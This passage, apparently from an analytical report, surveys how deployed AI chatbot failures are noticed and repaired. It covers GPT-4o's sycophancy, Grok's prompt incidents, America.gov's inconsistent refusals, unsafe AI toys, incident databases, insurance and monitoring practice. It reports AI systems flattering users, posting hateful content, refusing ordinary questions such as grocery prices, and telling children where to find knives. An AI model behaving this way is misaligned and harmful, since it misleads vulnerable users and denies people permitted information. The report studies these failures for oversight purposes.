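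OpenAI could not take back the advice ChatGPT had already given. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and the company admitted that it had only recently seen how many of them used it for deeply personal decisions. If one in 100,000 users (a hypothetical rate) had acted on bad encouragement that weekend, that would be 5,000 people. OpenAI published no estimate of how many did. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let personality problems block a release even when A/B test results look good. The second promise in effect gives a veto to the testers who were overruled.

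### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok replies to people who mention its account on X, so its mistakes there are public posts. On 14 May 2025, it began answering questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed within hours, and the replies stopped within about a day. xAI said in a statement on X that someone, whom it did not name, had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text was an instruction on how to respond on a political topic.

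xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch at all hours for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The system update that led Grok to praise Adolf Hitler came less than two months later and was active for 16 hours. According to xAI, the update had brought back old instructions, including that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok could therefore answer a hostile post with a hostile reply. xAI found the responsible lines by removing instructions one at a time and watching the effect, then deleted the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system. It thanked users on X for helping to identify the problem.

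According to xAI, an edited prompt caused the May failure and code that added text to the prompt caused the July one; the language model was not at fault either time. Engineers can find and remove both causes, as they can a bug in Firefox. But the remedies from May did not prevent the July failure. Requiring review of prompt edits does little good if other software can add text to the prompt unnoticed.

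xAI's explanation of the July episode also leaves something out. Anyone could read the published prompt by then, and it had gained a line days earlier telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The company removed that line on the day of the antisemitic posts. How much it contributed is hard to know from outside.

xAI deleted many of the posts. It could do nothing about the copies that people had already made, and some of those who copied them were presumably pleased with what Grok had written.

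### America.gov and the 2020 election

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot meant to become the single entrance to federal services. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built it and the General Services Administration runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions with information from about 29,000 government websites. People cannot yet apply for anything through it, but that feature is due in 2027.

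Reporters immediately asked the AI website America.gov about politics. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, says that when the agency's journalists asked about the 2020 election, the site answered that official sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the outcome. It also told them that recent global warming comes largely from human emissions and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Trump has disputed or played down all three points.

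The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that America.gov's first answers were generally based on evidence and backed by government records. At most they were off-topic, if the government wanted the chatbot to discuss only government services. Even that is unclear, because the deployer decides what is on-topic, and the developers had evidently included material unrelated to those services on purpose. Anyone who typed "play Minecraft" got a bureaucratic version of the poem that ends the game.

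The chatbot's answers then changed several times. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) compares replies to one question about grocery prices over the first day. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) does the same for Axios on the second day, with help from Lotz's colleagues in other states. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (AFP, 2026), published in The Straits Times, adds a few more replies.

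| When | What reporters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | Grocery prices | An answer with official data |
| Tuesday, while Trump was still speaking at the launch | The 2020 election, Trump's impeachment and felony convictions | A refusal to answer "political questions" |
| Tuesday afternoon | Grocery prices | A refusal |
| Tuesday evening | Similar claims by Trump | Answers again |
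| Wednesday, about 9:15 am | The 2020 election, 6 January, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refusals for Lotz, but a colleague in Arkansas learned that Biden had won |
| Wednesday afternoon | The same three subjects | Answers again |

On Wednesday the chatbot also refused to answer AFP about election fraud, but it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

Reporters established that the chatbot became narrower within hours and that the change was neither complete nor steady, but not who or what caused it. Fortune blamed the White House in its headline, and Legum wrote that the administration had made the site less useful, but AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House told Axios only that it would continue to update America.gov with accurate and reliable information. The General Services Administration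 did not immediately respond to Lotz's question about guardrails.

Lotz also asked experts for innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former senior technology official in the government's personnel office, suggested that such questions may be on the borderline of what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers is random. If a chatbot refuses a question half the time, and three reporters each ask it once, there is a 75% chance that they will get a mix of answers and refusals. Gemini and Grok might also treat the same question differently. And America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours, so one user can get an old reply while another gets a new one.

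Chance alone is a weak explanation for the first change. During the launch event, the chatbot began refusing questions on several subjects that it had been answering that morning, and the refusals were worded similarly. Most likely, somebody added or tightened an instruction or a guardrail. But a single lasting change doesn't explain why the replies kept switching for more than a day, since stored answers would have expired within two hours. Either staff made several changes or a new rule produced inconsistent replies to borderline questions. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that it could be a matter of probability, but that the guardrails could also be pushing the output towards what the president's party wants. Nobody outside the project can tell which explanation is right without seeing the instructions. Users of Grok, by contrast, could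 read its prompt.

Little in this case needed to be undone. Senator Adam Schiff had posted a screenshot of the answer about Biden on the first day, so the government could not have withdrawn it anyway. For users, the refusals may have been the main fault. Grocery prices are official statistics, and a person who asked for them on Tuesday afternoon got no answer. A refusal isn't an output failure by the definition used so far, so a deployer that counted only output failures would have recorded an improvement that afternoon.

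### AI toys in November 2026

The toy cases began with tests by outsiders. A BBC Wales reporter tried a plush toy called Doubao, sold online in Britain for £75 as My Baby Bunny and marketed for children as young as three. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the toy apparently misheard her when she asked it to define the word "sexual". It replied, "I can't help with killing you", told her to call the emergency services and advised her to move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. When she pointed out that she had not mentioned self-harm, it apologised.

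This reads like a standard crisis message for a distressed adult, triggered by a speech recognition error. Such a message is a sensible protection in a general chatbot, but in a toy for three-year-olds it was the output failure.

The Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat for children aged three and up, was advertised as offering "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay". Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that it told NBC News's testers about mass killings and rape in Myanmar, described in detail how Soviet soldiers massacred Polish prisoners, and defined gang rape. Other toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning or had trouble spelling "apple".

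The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested seven toys for its annual safety report. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and explained where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda listed ten places to look for knives in the house. The filters in both toys became less reliable during long conversations, which a child may have with a favourite toy. A maker that tested only single questions would therefore have missed much of the problem.

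Some toys did better. When the BBC asked Grem, made by the American firm Curio, about matters such as running away from home, the toy suggested turning to an adult. PIRG found that the Miko 3, a small robot, protested less than in earlier tests when testers ended a conversation, and that parents could now switch its chatbot off entirely.

The manufacturers made almost none of the changes that followed. Retailers did, by taking products off sale:

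- Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw the Pixie-Paw after NBC contacted them. Amazon still offered it on 17 November.
- By 20 November Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed the toys that a watchdog report had flagged, as Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reported for a California television station.
- On 23 November more than 150 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay asking them to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. By 2 December Amazon was well into removing most of them, about two weeks after the PIRG and NBC tests, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*.

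Amazon now requires brands that sell AI toys to get approval first and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reported that a few toys had still got past Amazon's controls and that eBay had not taken similar action. Amazon removed toys from Curio and Miko as well as from Contixo, GoLabs and Alilo, which included brands that had done well in tests along with the worst ones. Removing a listing is a crude measure, but it takes Amazon only minutes and doesn't require access to the toy's system prompt, which Amazon cannot rewrite.

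Fixing a toy that families already own means changing its software or switching off the service behind it, and it isn't clear who could do either for Doubao. The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and several companies it thought might be the manufacturer, but never found out who makes it. Nobody could explain or correct the reply. Other toys may be in the same position. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that a plush bunny that gave sexualised answers was one of at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

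An earlier case went better because both the manufacturer and the model's provider were known. In November 2025 PIRG found that Kumma, a talking bear made by FoloToy, discussed sexual kinks and gave tips on finding and lighting matches. FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety audit, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*. CNN (2025) reported PIRG's announcement that OpenAI had told the group about suspending the toy's developer. When a provider cuts off a developer, this can affect all the developer's toys that depend on the provider's model, including those already sold, though they may stop talking altogether.

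PIRG and NBC had published similar findings about AI toys in 2025, so a manufacturer that launched one in 2026 had ample warning. Legislators in two states have since restricted these toys rather than wait for manufacturers to fix them. In September 2026, California passed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain chatbot toys for children under 16, starting on 1 January 2027. New York followed on 24 November with a five-year moratorium on such toys for children aged 12 and under, which takes effect on 22 February 2027.

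### How long the changes took

| Case | Who noticed | First change | Time until that change | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A customer | A promise to update the chatbot | 89 days | Two flights at full fare |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, partly through user feedback | A new system prompt, then the old model | 3 days, then about 2 more | Advice that people had followed |
| Grok, May | Users of X | Removal of the unauthorised instruction | About a day | Copies of the posts |
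| Grok, July | Users of X | Removal of old instructions | 16 hours | Copies of the posts |
| America.gov | Journalists | Refusals on political subjects, later partly reversed | Hours | Screenshots |
| AI toys | Journalists and a consumer group | Removal from online shops | 3 days to about 2 weeks after the November tests appeared | Toys in homes |

The times are not strictly comparable. For GPT-4o and Grok, they start when the faulty version went live. For Air Canada, they start with one customer's conversation, when the wrong answer may already have been on the website for months. For the toys, they start when test results were published, after parents had been buying the products for some time. This makes the figures for Air Canada and the toys too low by comparison, so the true gap between them and the others is larger than it looks.

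Hosting explains part of that gap. OpenAI, xAI and whoever changed America.gov each controlled a single running service and could change it for everyone. But Air Canada's chatbot was also on the airline's own website, and the airline still took nearly three months to acknowledge one wrong sentence. It could have corrected the answer quickly, but apparently nobody was responsible for checking it. The hosted products that changed fast all had large audiences that complained in public at once, while Moffatt was writing to a customer service inbox.

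Most of the delay in the GPT-4o case also came before the repair. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and decide what to do, then only hours to change the prompt. At the furniture shop's invented rate of 33 failed conversations a day, a fault affects about 22 conversations if it lasts 16 hours, about 165 if it lasts five days, and almost 3,000 if it lasts 89 days. The shop would prevent more failed conversations by noticing faults sooner than by speeding up an edit that already takes minutes.

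A fast change may also be a bad one. OpenAI restored the version in use just before the update. America.gov changed at least as quickly, but apparently lost some accurate answers without gaining anything users would want. xAI repaired the May fault within about a day, but its new controls covered one route into the prompt and left another open. In that sense, the cases fit the earlier experiments, in which repairing one fault often did little about the next or disturbed something else.

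The toy cases support the view that some decisions have to be made before the sale. A manufacturer that runs the model on its own server can correct a toy bear after selling it, but only if the manufacturer is still in business, knows about the fault and is willing to fix it. Buyers can't easily check any of this from a listing. The retailers could have checked before they listed the toys, as Amazon now says it does.

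### Failures that never become public

These cases are a biased sample, because a failure becomes public only if somebody recognises it, can prove it and finds an audience for it. All three happen within minutes when a chatbot praises Hitler on a social network. But a customer who gets the wrong returns period from a chatbot usually doesn't know the answer is wrong. The Air Canada error became famous only because Moffatt kept a screenshot and was persistent enough to take a claim of less than C$900 to a tribunal.

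Case reports also leave out problems that companies fix privately. A deployer that finds a bad answer in its own records and quickly corrects it has little reason to announce this, and neither does a company that abandons an update because its testers dislike it. If OpenAI had listened to its testers in April 2025, there would have been no failure to report, and other companies would have learned less about A/B tests.

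For this reason, the cases are weak evidence of how well companies find their own failures. Suppose 100 products have a serious output failure in some year. Staff find and fix 70 of the failures without telling anyone, 25 go unnoticed, and outsiders expose the remaining five in the press. Someone who knew only the press reports would conclude that outsiders find every failure, although the companies found 70 of the 75 that anyone noticed. These numbers are invented, and companies could find a much smaller share of their failures, but the public cases would look the same.

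The repair times in the table could be shorter or longer than is typical. Publicity puts pressure on a company, just as software vendors patched vulnerabilities faster once somebody had published them, so failures that customers experience but don't publicize probably last longer than the ones in the table. Failures that good monitoring catches early may be shorter than any of them. The unpublicized failures that last longer worry customers more and are also harder to study.

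The toy tests are also biased, because adults chose the toys and asked questions designed to find the toys' limits. Such tests can show what a toy is capable of saying, but they are a poor way to estimate how often a child hears it. A four-year-old is unlikely to ask about Myanmar, but a child may well ask where babies come from or where the knives are, and the makers could have tried those questions before selling the toys.

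The explanations also deserve some caution, because OpenAI and xAI wrote the only detailed accounts of what went wrong inside their products, and no outsider has checked them against internal records. OpenAI's account is more convincing because the company admitted to a decision that made it look bad. xAI blamed the May incident on an unnamed person who broke the rules, which may be true but is also what a company would like its customers to believe. Databases of AI incidents contain far more cases than these five, but they include only failures that somebody noticed.

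## Counts of incidents, lawsuits and financial losses

The third premise of the argument against delaying security work on generative AI products is that output failures do damage from the first day. Air Canada's loss from its chatbot's wrong answer was tiny for a company of its size, but a firm deciding when to spend money on safety needs to know the total cost of such failures. Researchers and insurers have looked for that total in press reports, company accounts, court records and insurance claims.

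### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, a research project, held 1,597 incidents by late July 2026. It takes its cases mainly from news reports. Anyone can submit one, and the project keeps a leaderboard of submitters to encourage submissions, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that relies mainly on software to scan reputable media for reports of harm. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* says the monitor took in about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, a rate of nearly 4,000 a year.

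The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began by sorting cases from the AI Incident Database, so the two sources are not independent. One of its two classification schemes records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and when it arose. The other assigns each case to one of seven risk domains, with 24 subdomains. The tracker counted 453 incidents for 2025. TechRound reported that the news site Cybernews counted 346 in the AI Incident Database for the same year. Some of the gap is probably due to timing, since editors can add a 2025 incident long after the year has ended.

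Most of these cases have little relevance to products like the furniture shop's assistant. Of the 346 incidents, 179 involved deepfakes, generated images, recordings or videos that imitate real people. In many of those cases, the tool worked as its user intended and someone else was harmed. The database also covers AI that doesn't generate content for users. For example, Incident 1697, on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page, concerns a California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing.

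Classifying incidents better would help to separate chatbot errors from fakes made by fraudsters. Some schemes classify incidents by harm and others by the cause of the failure, which matters more for this purpose. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes of both kinds, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

### What counts as an incident

Definitions of an incident also differ. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. The European Union's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which requires an outcome such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or serious damage to property.

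Applied to the furniture shop, the three definitions would probably give these results:

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes a school essay | No | No | No |
| A made-up returns period costs a customer $40 | Probably | Arguable | No |
| A customer realises in time that advice on fixing a wardrobe is dangerous | Yes, as near harm | No | No |
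| A wardrobe falls after bad advice and badly injures a child | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Newspapers would probably report only the child's injury, so the databases would probably miss the other three events even if their definitions included them. An off-topic answer such as the essay is an output failure, but it does not meet any of these definitions of an incident.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask when one incident ends and another begins. If the shop's assistant gives 200 customers the same wrong returns period, that could be one incident or 200. If a database has one entry for the flattering GPT-4o update, which reached all of ChatGPT's users, the update counts the same as Air Canada's answer to Jake Moffatt. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how many people got a bad answer, and an even worse measure of how much those answers cost.

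### Rising totals

*Reported AI losses understate true risk* (Gibson, 2026) gives the MIT tracker's figures as 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. Part of the rise surely reflects an increase in actual incidents. But journalists have also become more interested in AI, and an odd answer that nobody would have written about in 2019 may now get a headline. A few active volunteers can also raise the total.

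Incident counts can also rise because people use AI more. If people used AI four times as much in 2025 as in 2023 (a hypothetical figure), then incidents per use fell by more than a third, even though the count grew two and a half times. None of the three databases records use, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Companies could report the incidents that the press ignores, but they seldom do. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found too little reporting by AI developers and users.

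### Incidents in securities filings

Companies listed in the United States have to tell investors about important events and risks, so their filings are a good place to look for costly failures. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether incidents in the AI Incident Database also appeared in these filings. Both are independent researchers with no evident product to sell. They registered their analysis plan before making the final estimates, which left them less room to pick the method with the most striking result.

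The study tried to match each of the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 to a US company with searchable filings. It excluded 398 incidents that named only individuals or generic actors, 400 involving organisations that could not be matched with confidence, 243 at private companies, 26 at foreign-listed companies and 15 at companies that had since left the stock market. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 86, Meta 81, Tesla 36 and Microsoft 35, together more than three-quarters of the 307.

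For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current-event reports from the 12 months after it. They looked for mentions of the system's name, the type of technology and the type of harm, and graded the closest match.

| Closest match in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A resulting lawsuit, investigation or similar, without the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
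| A general warning about the same technology or the same kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Chincholikar and Chawla treat seven incidents, or 2.3 percent, as the most that investors could have traced. The classification of the three cases in the second row is uncertain because a second reader put each of them in a different row.

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm in the event. For example, a filing that warns about chatbots and privacy would match a chatbot's false answer only on the technology. Similarly, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which covers more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024, but that many of the passages were generic.

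Large sums appeared in only two of the seven cases. Zillow, a property website, took charges of about $304 million to close a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm's valuations. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Neither loss came from text or images that a model generated for a customer.

The sample included 127 such failures, of which 70 involved misinformation or other harmful content and 57 were generative-AI errors. None led to a disclosure of the event or its legal consequences. If the seven disclosures had fallen at random among the 307 incidents, the chance of both groups having none would have been about 2 percent. This suggests that these failures are less likely to lead to disclosures, but the two groups were singled out because they had none, and incidents at the same company are not independent.

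The main result held up in several checks. Searching 24 months of filings instead of 12 did not change it. Excluding the five companies with the most incidents lowered the share of incidents that investors could not trace from 97.7 to 92.5 percent, though only 53 incidents remained. Chincholikar and Chawla also read all the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents where they had found no disclosure, and again found none. But 40 incidents are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as about 7 percent. At that rate, they would have overlooked some 20 disclosures among the other 300 incidents, three times as many as they found.

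### What the missing disclosures leave open

A company has to disclose an event in its filings only if the event is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. This is the main reason the filings cannot show that generated output costs large companies almost nothing. For an uncertain event such as a pending lawsuit, materiality depends on both the event's probability and size. A loss of $50 million is half the profit of a company that earns $100 million a year, but only 0.05 percent of the profit of one that earns $100 billion. Most incidents in the sample happened at very large companies, where even an expensive failure can be immaterial.

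The selection also excluded many of the firms most relevant here. OpenAI and xAI were private when GPT-4o and Grok failed in 2025, and Air Canada is not a US domestic filer. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search earnings calls, websites or press releases outside the filings, where companies may have told investors about incidents.

There is also little evidence that companies disclose severe incidents in their filings more often than limited ones. They made a traceable disclosure for 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones. With so few disclosures, the study would probably have missed even a threefold difference in disclosure rates.

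The closest comparison is with cyber attacks, which US companies must disclose in some cases. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a material cyber incident within four business days of judging it material. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) takes this rule as a model for AI. State laws separately require companies to notify people whose data has leaked. No comparable US duty covered AI incidents in the period that Chincholikar and Chawla studied.

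Cyber incidents are also easier to count. A break-in usually has a recognisable beginning, a number of stolen records and a repair bill. Nobody keeps a similar tally when a chatbot misleads people about refunds, and the provider and the deployer may each regard it as the other's problem. Cyber filings cover events that a rule required companies to assess, whereas the four AI incidents surfaced without such a rule. Even so, cyber filings are incomplete. Chincholikar and Chawla cite earlier research which found that companies under-report attacks visible through other channels.

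Share prices might show what investors think a failure costs, whether or not the company reports it. Researchers have estimated the effect of data breaches by comparing a company's share price in the days around the news with the price they would have expected from the rest of the market. Chincholikar and Chawla leave applying this method to AI incidents for future work. At the biggest companies, it would detect only very large losses. If a company is worth $1 trillion and its shares move by 1 percent on an ordinary day, its value changes by $10 billion, so a $50 million loss would be too small to detect.

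Small losses spread over many firms are even harder to see. If the furniture shop honours the wrong returns period for its 200 customers at $40 each, it loses $8,000, which is too little for a lawsuit, a newspaper story or, probably, an insurance claim. If 50,000 deployers each made one mistake of that size in a year, together they would lose $400 million, more than Zillow's charge, and none of the counts described so far would include it. These figures are invented, but the real total could be large or small without changing the published counts.

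### Who gets sued

Court records cover firms of all sizes, including private ones. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 report by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the nonprofit research organisation RAND, compares lawsuits with incidents. It was written mainly for the insurance industry. Hinton (2026) gives the report's main figures in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Of 713 generative-AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, 599 (84 percent) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of 249 generative-AI lawsuits, 150 (60 percent) alleged that developers had infringed intellectual property or trained their models improperly.

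The counts of incidents and lawsuits have little to do with products like a shop's chatbot. Impersonators and propagandists cause many of the incidents, and most of the lawsuits are about how companies built their models. Writing for insurance brokers, Sellers (2026) says in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that businesses that only deploy someone else's model "barely register".

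This is weak evidence against the third premise, because deployers that were losing large sums to angry customers should appear among the defendants. Lawsuits take a long time, and many of these products are new. Customers with small losses also have little reason to hire a lawyer, and small claims like Moffatt's will seldom enter a database of AI lawsuits.

According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, another count, in a report produced with MIT and the firm Testudo, found more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. The two totals differ by a factor of nearly three, presumably because the two studies used different criteria for which cases count as generative-AI lawsuits. Patent and copyright claims together made up only about 23 percent of the lawsuits in the report. The report also concluded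 that deployers bear most of the risk. Testudo is an insurance technology company, so it has an interest in deployers believing that.

Testudo also put the median payment in settled AI lawsuits at $4 million, Reuters (2025) reported. A typical output failure probably costs far less, because people rarely sue over small sums. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* describes a much larger claim, in which Wolf River Electric, a solar company, seeks at least $110 million from Google, alleging that AI Overviews defamed it. A court may award much less or nothing.

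Lawyers who rely on generated text have begun to cost their insurers money. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) describes a survey in which underwriters of malpractice cover for law firms reported rising losses. Courts have also punished firms for filings that contained fabricated AI-generated citations. In these cases, false output harms the business that uses the AI, even if its customers never see the chatbot.

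IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that plaintiffs' lawyers have found repeatable ways to bring claims over data collected by website tools, including chatbots. A company that deploys a chatbot can face such claims even if the chatbot's answers are good, so the number of lawsuits involving chatbots could rise while their answers improve.

### Allianz's case that the losses are hidden

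Allianz Commercial, a large insurer of businesses, thinks that recorded losses from AI are far below the actual losses. According to its report of 19 November 2026, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data, although businesses now rank it second among their worries. Michael Daum, who leads the company's centre for AI claims, called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg" (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

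Most insurers have no way yet of tracking AI claims. They label claims by the type of policy, so a loss in which AI played a part may be recorded under cyber, product liability, crime, or directors' and officers' liability, which covers managers accused of misconduct. Employees also use AI tools without approval, so nobody may know that a model was involved in a loss.

Allianz proposes four categories:

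- Direct AI losses, in which a system's wrong action, advice or other output is the main cause of the harm.
- AI-related losses, such as a suit by shareholders who say that a company exaggerated what its AI could do.
- AI-accelerated losses, in which criminals use AI for fraud or cyber attacks.
- AI-dependency losses, in which something else fails and a company's reliance on AI makes the damage worse.

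Output failures would fall only in the first category, which also covers machines that generate no text or images. Allianz's example is a truck crash in which a driver-assistance system allegedly failed to detect a vehicle in the blind spot. The insurer estimates that a case like this, or a shareholder suit about exaggerated claims, could cost the industry about $100 million. In another case, a cyber-related outage at a retailer that used AI to run its warehouses forced staff to go back to paper, and they picked the wrong products.

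Allianz's argument about labels is convincing, and the company is well placed to make it because it can see its own claims. The argument shows that the recorded total is too low but not by how much, and the published examples contain very little about chatbots. Allianz also sells insurance and advice on risk, so it benefits if businesses think the hidden part is large. AXA XL, another insurer, has the same interest. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM, which named "defective output causing third-party loss" as one of four AI scenarios that could each involve different policies. AXA XL did not specify which policy would pay.

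### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers have also started to change their contracts, which is better evidence of what they believe than their reports are. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* relays a Financial Times report that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked regulators to allow new exclusions for AI claims.

According to Hinton's account of the RAND report, Berkley's exclusion applies to practically everything a company might do with AI, including the content it generates, staff training and its public statements about AI. ISO, whose standard forms appear in more than 80 percent of US property and casualty policies, has offered narrower exclusions since January 2026. These remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) caused by generative AI. Insurers can choose whether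 to adopt them, and Hinton notes that RAND has no data on how many have.

Other insurers sell the cover that these exclusions remove. Munich Re insures developers and deployers against losses from hallucination, bias, harmful content and models that perform worse than promised. Specialists such as Armilla and AIUC offer separate AI policies. In 2024, Coalition added cover for some security failures and fraudulent payment instructions involving AI, but not for every bad answer. The largest group of insurers has neither included nor excluded AI in its policies. RAND expects this to lead to disputes because the older wording was written without chatbots in mind.

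Insurers also avoid risks that they cannot estimate or that could affect many customers at once, so exclusions are not evidence that past losses were high. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, singles out the problems of very large possible losses, high average losses, and customers who know more about their risk than the insurer does.

Shared models worry insurers because one fault can cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million because of its AI assistant. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the shops' losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in a year is below 1 in 500. If all the shops instead rent the same model and a fault in it hits them together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out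 of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It could reasonably refuse to sell that policy even if no shop had ever had such a loss.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) fears that such refusals will discourage businesses from using AI. They could also make deployers more careful. If a customer follows the furniture shop's bad advice and a wardrobe injures a child, the shop's ordinary liability policy might pay, unless it contains the ISO exclusion. With the exclusion, the shop bears the cost itself. By Anderson's reasoning about who pays for a failure, this gives the shop a stronger motive to check the advice before launch. Even without the exclusion, a policy limited to injury and property damage would not pay for a made-up returns period, which causes neither.

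## How deployed products are monitored, and what surveys find about practice

Post-deployment monitoring is measuring how a system behaves once it is in real use. It is meant to let the company notice problems before anyone else does. At Air Canada a customer noticed the wrong answer, and users of X noticed Grok's posts. A shop can honour a wrongly stated returns period, or claim on its insurance, only after somebody has noticed the error.

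### From a logged conversation to a repair

Suppose the furniture shop accepts returns for 30 days, and one morning its assistant starts telling customers they have 60 days. About ten customers a day get the wrong answer.

Monitoring starts with logging. The shop's software saves each question and answer, along with what went into the answer: the system prompt in use at the time, the model version, the pages the search retrieved and any tools the model used. If the shop saves only the question and answer, staff can see that an answer was wrong but not why. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, explains that a poor answer may come from a missing page, an irrelevant page or a model that misused the right page. Each cause needs a different repair. The refund agent's log also has to include every step, because an agent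 can reach a correct result through an unsafe action.

Logs also create risks. The shop's logs contain names and addresses, and the talking bear's would contain children's voices. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues lists possible harm to privacy and security among the barriers to monitoring. Deleting logs early protects customers but makes it harder to find those who received a wrong answer last month.

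The next step is to read a sample of the conversations, because reading all 100,000 a month, at two minutes each, would take about 3,300 hours, or the work of about twenty people. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how common ordinary failures are, but it is likely to miss rare ones. If ten conversations a month contain dangerous advice about fixing wardrobes to walls, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. The shop should therefore also pick out every conversation that mentions wall fixings, an injury or a complaint. It can't use this second group to estimate a failure rate, because it chose those conversations for being suspicious.

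An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, can review far more of them than people can. It receives the conversation, the relevant documents and written criteria, such as whether the answer gives a returns period that differs from the shop's policy. It outputs a grade, often with a reason. Its accuracy depends heavily on those documents. If the assistant said 60 days because the policy page had the wrong number, a judge that compares the answer with that page will pass it.

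Staff then read conversations the judge model flagged, and some it passed, and decide which are real failures and how serious they are, which is slow work. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how human annotation should interact with a model acting as judge, and Rao and colleagues treat the balance between the two as an open question.

An alert notifies someone when the number of failures passes a threshold. The threshold is hard to set because the number also varies by chance. If the judge reads every conversation and flags 2.88 percent of them, the shop gets about 96 flags a day, and chance will move that number between roughly 77 and 115 on most days. The wrong returns period adds about nine flags a day, which would be hard to notice within that range. But if the shop counts flags by topic, and returns normally produce two a day, those nine extra flags bring the count to eleven,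 which is an obvious increase.

Finally, a named person with permission to act has to repair the fault. A workshop participant complained that it was often unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". For the returns period, the repair means correcting the page or the prompt, running the saved questions again to check the new answers, and searching the log for customers who still believe they have 60 days. The shop can also keep those questions as a test for the next model update.

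### Why the server charts stay flat

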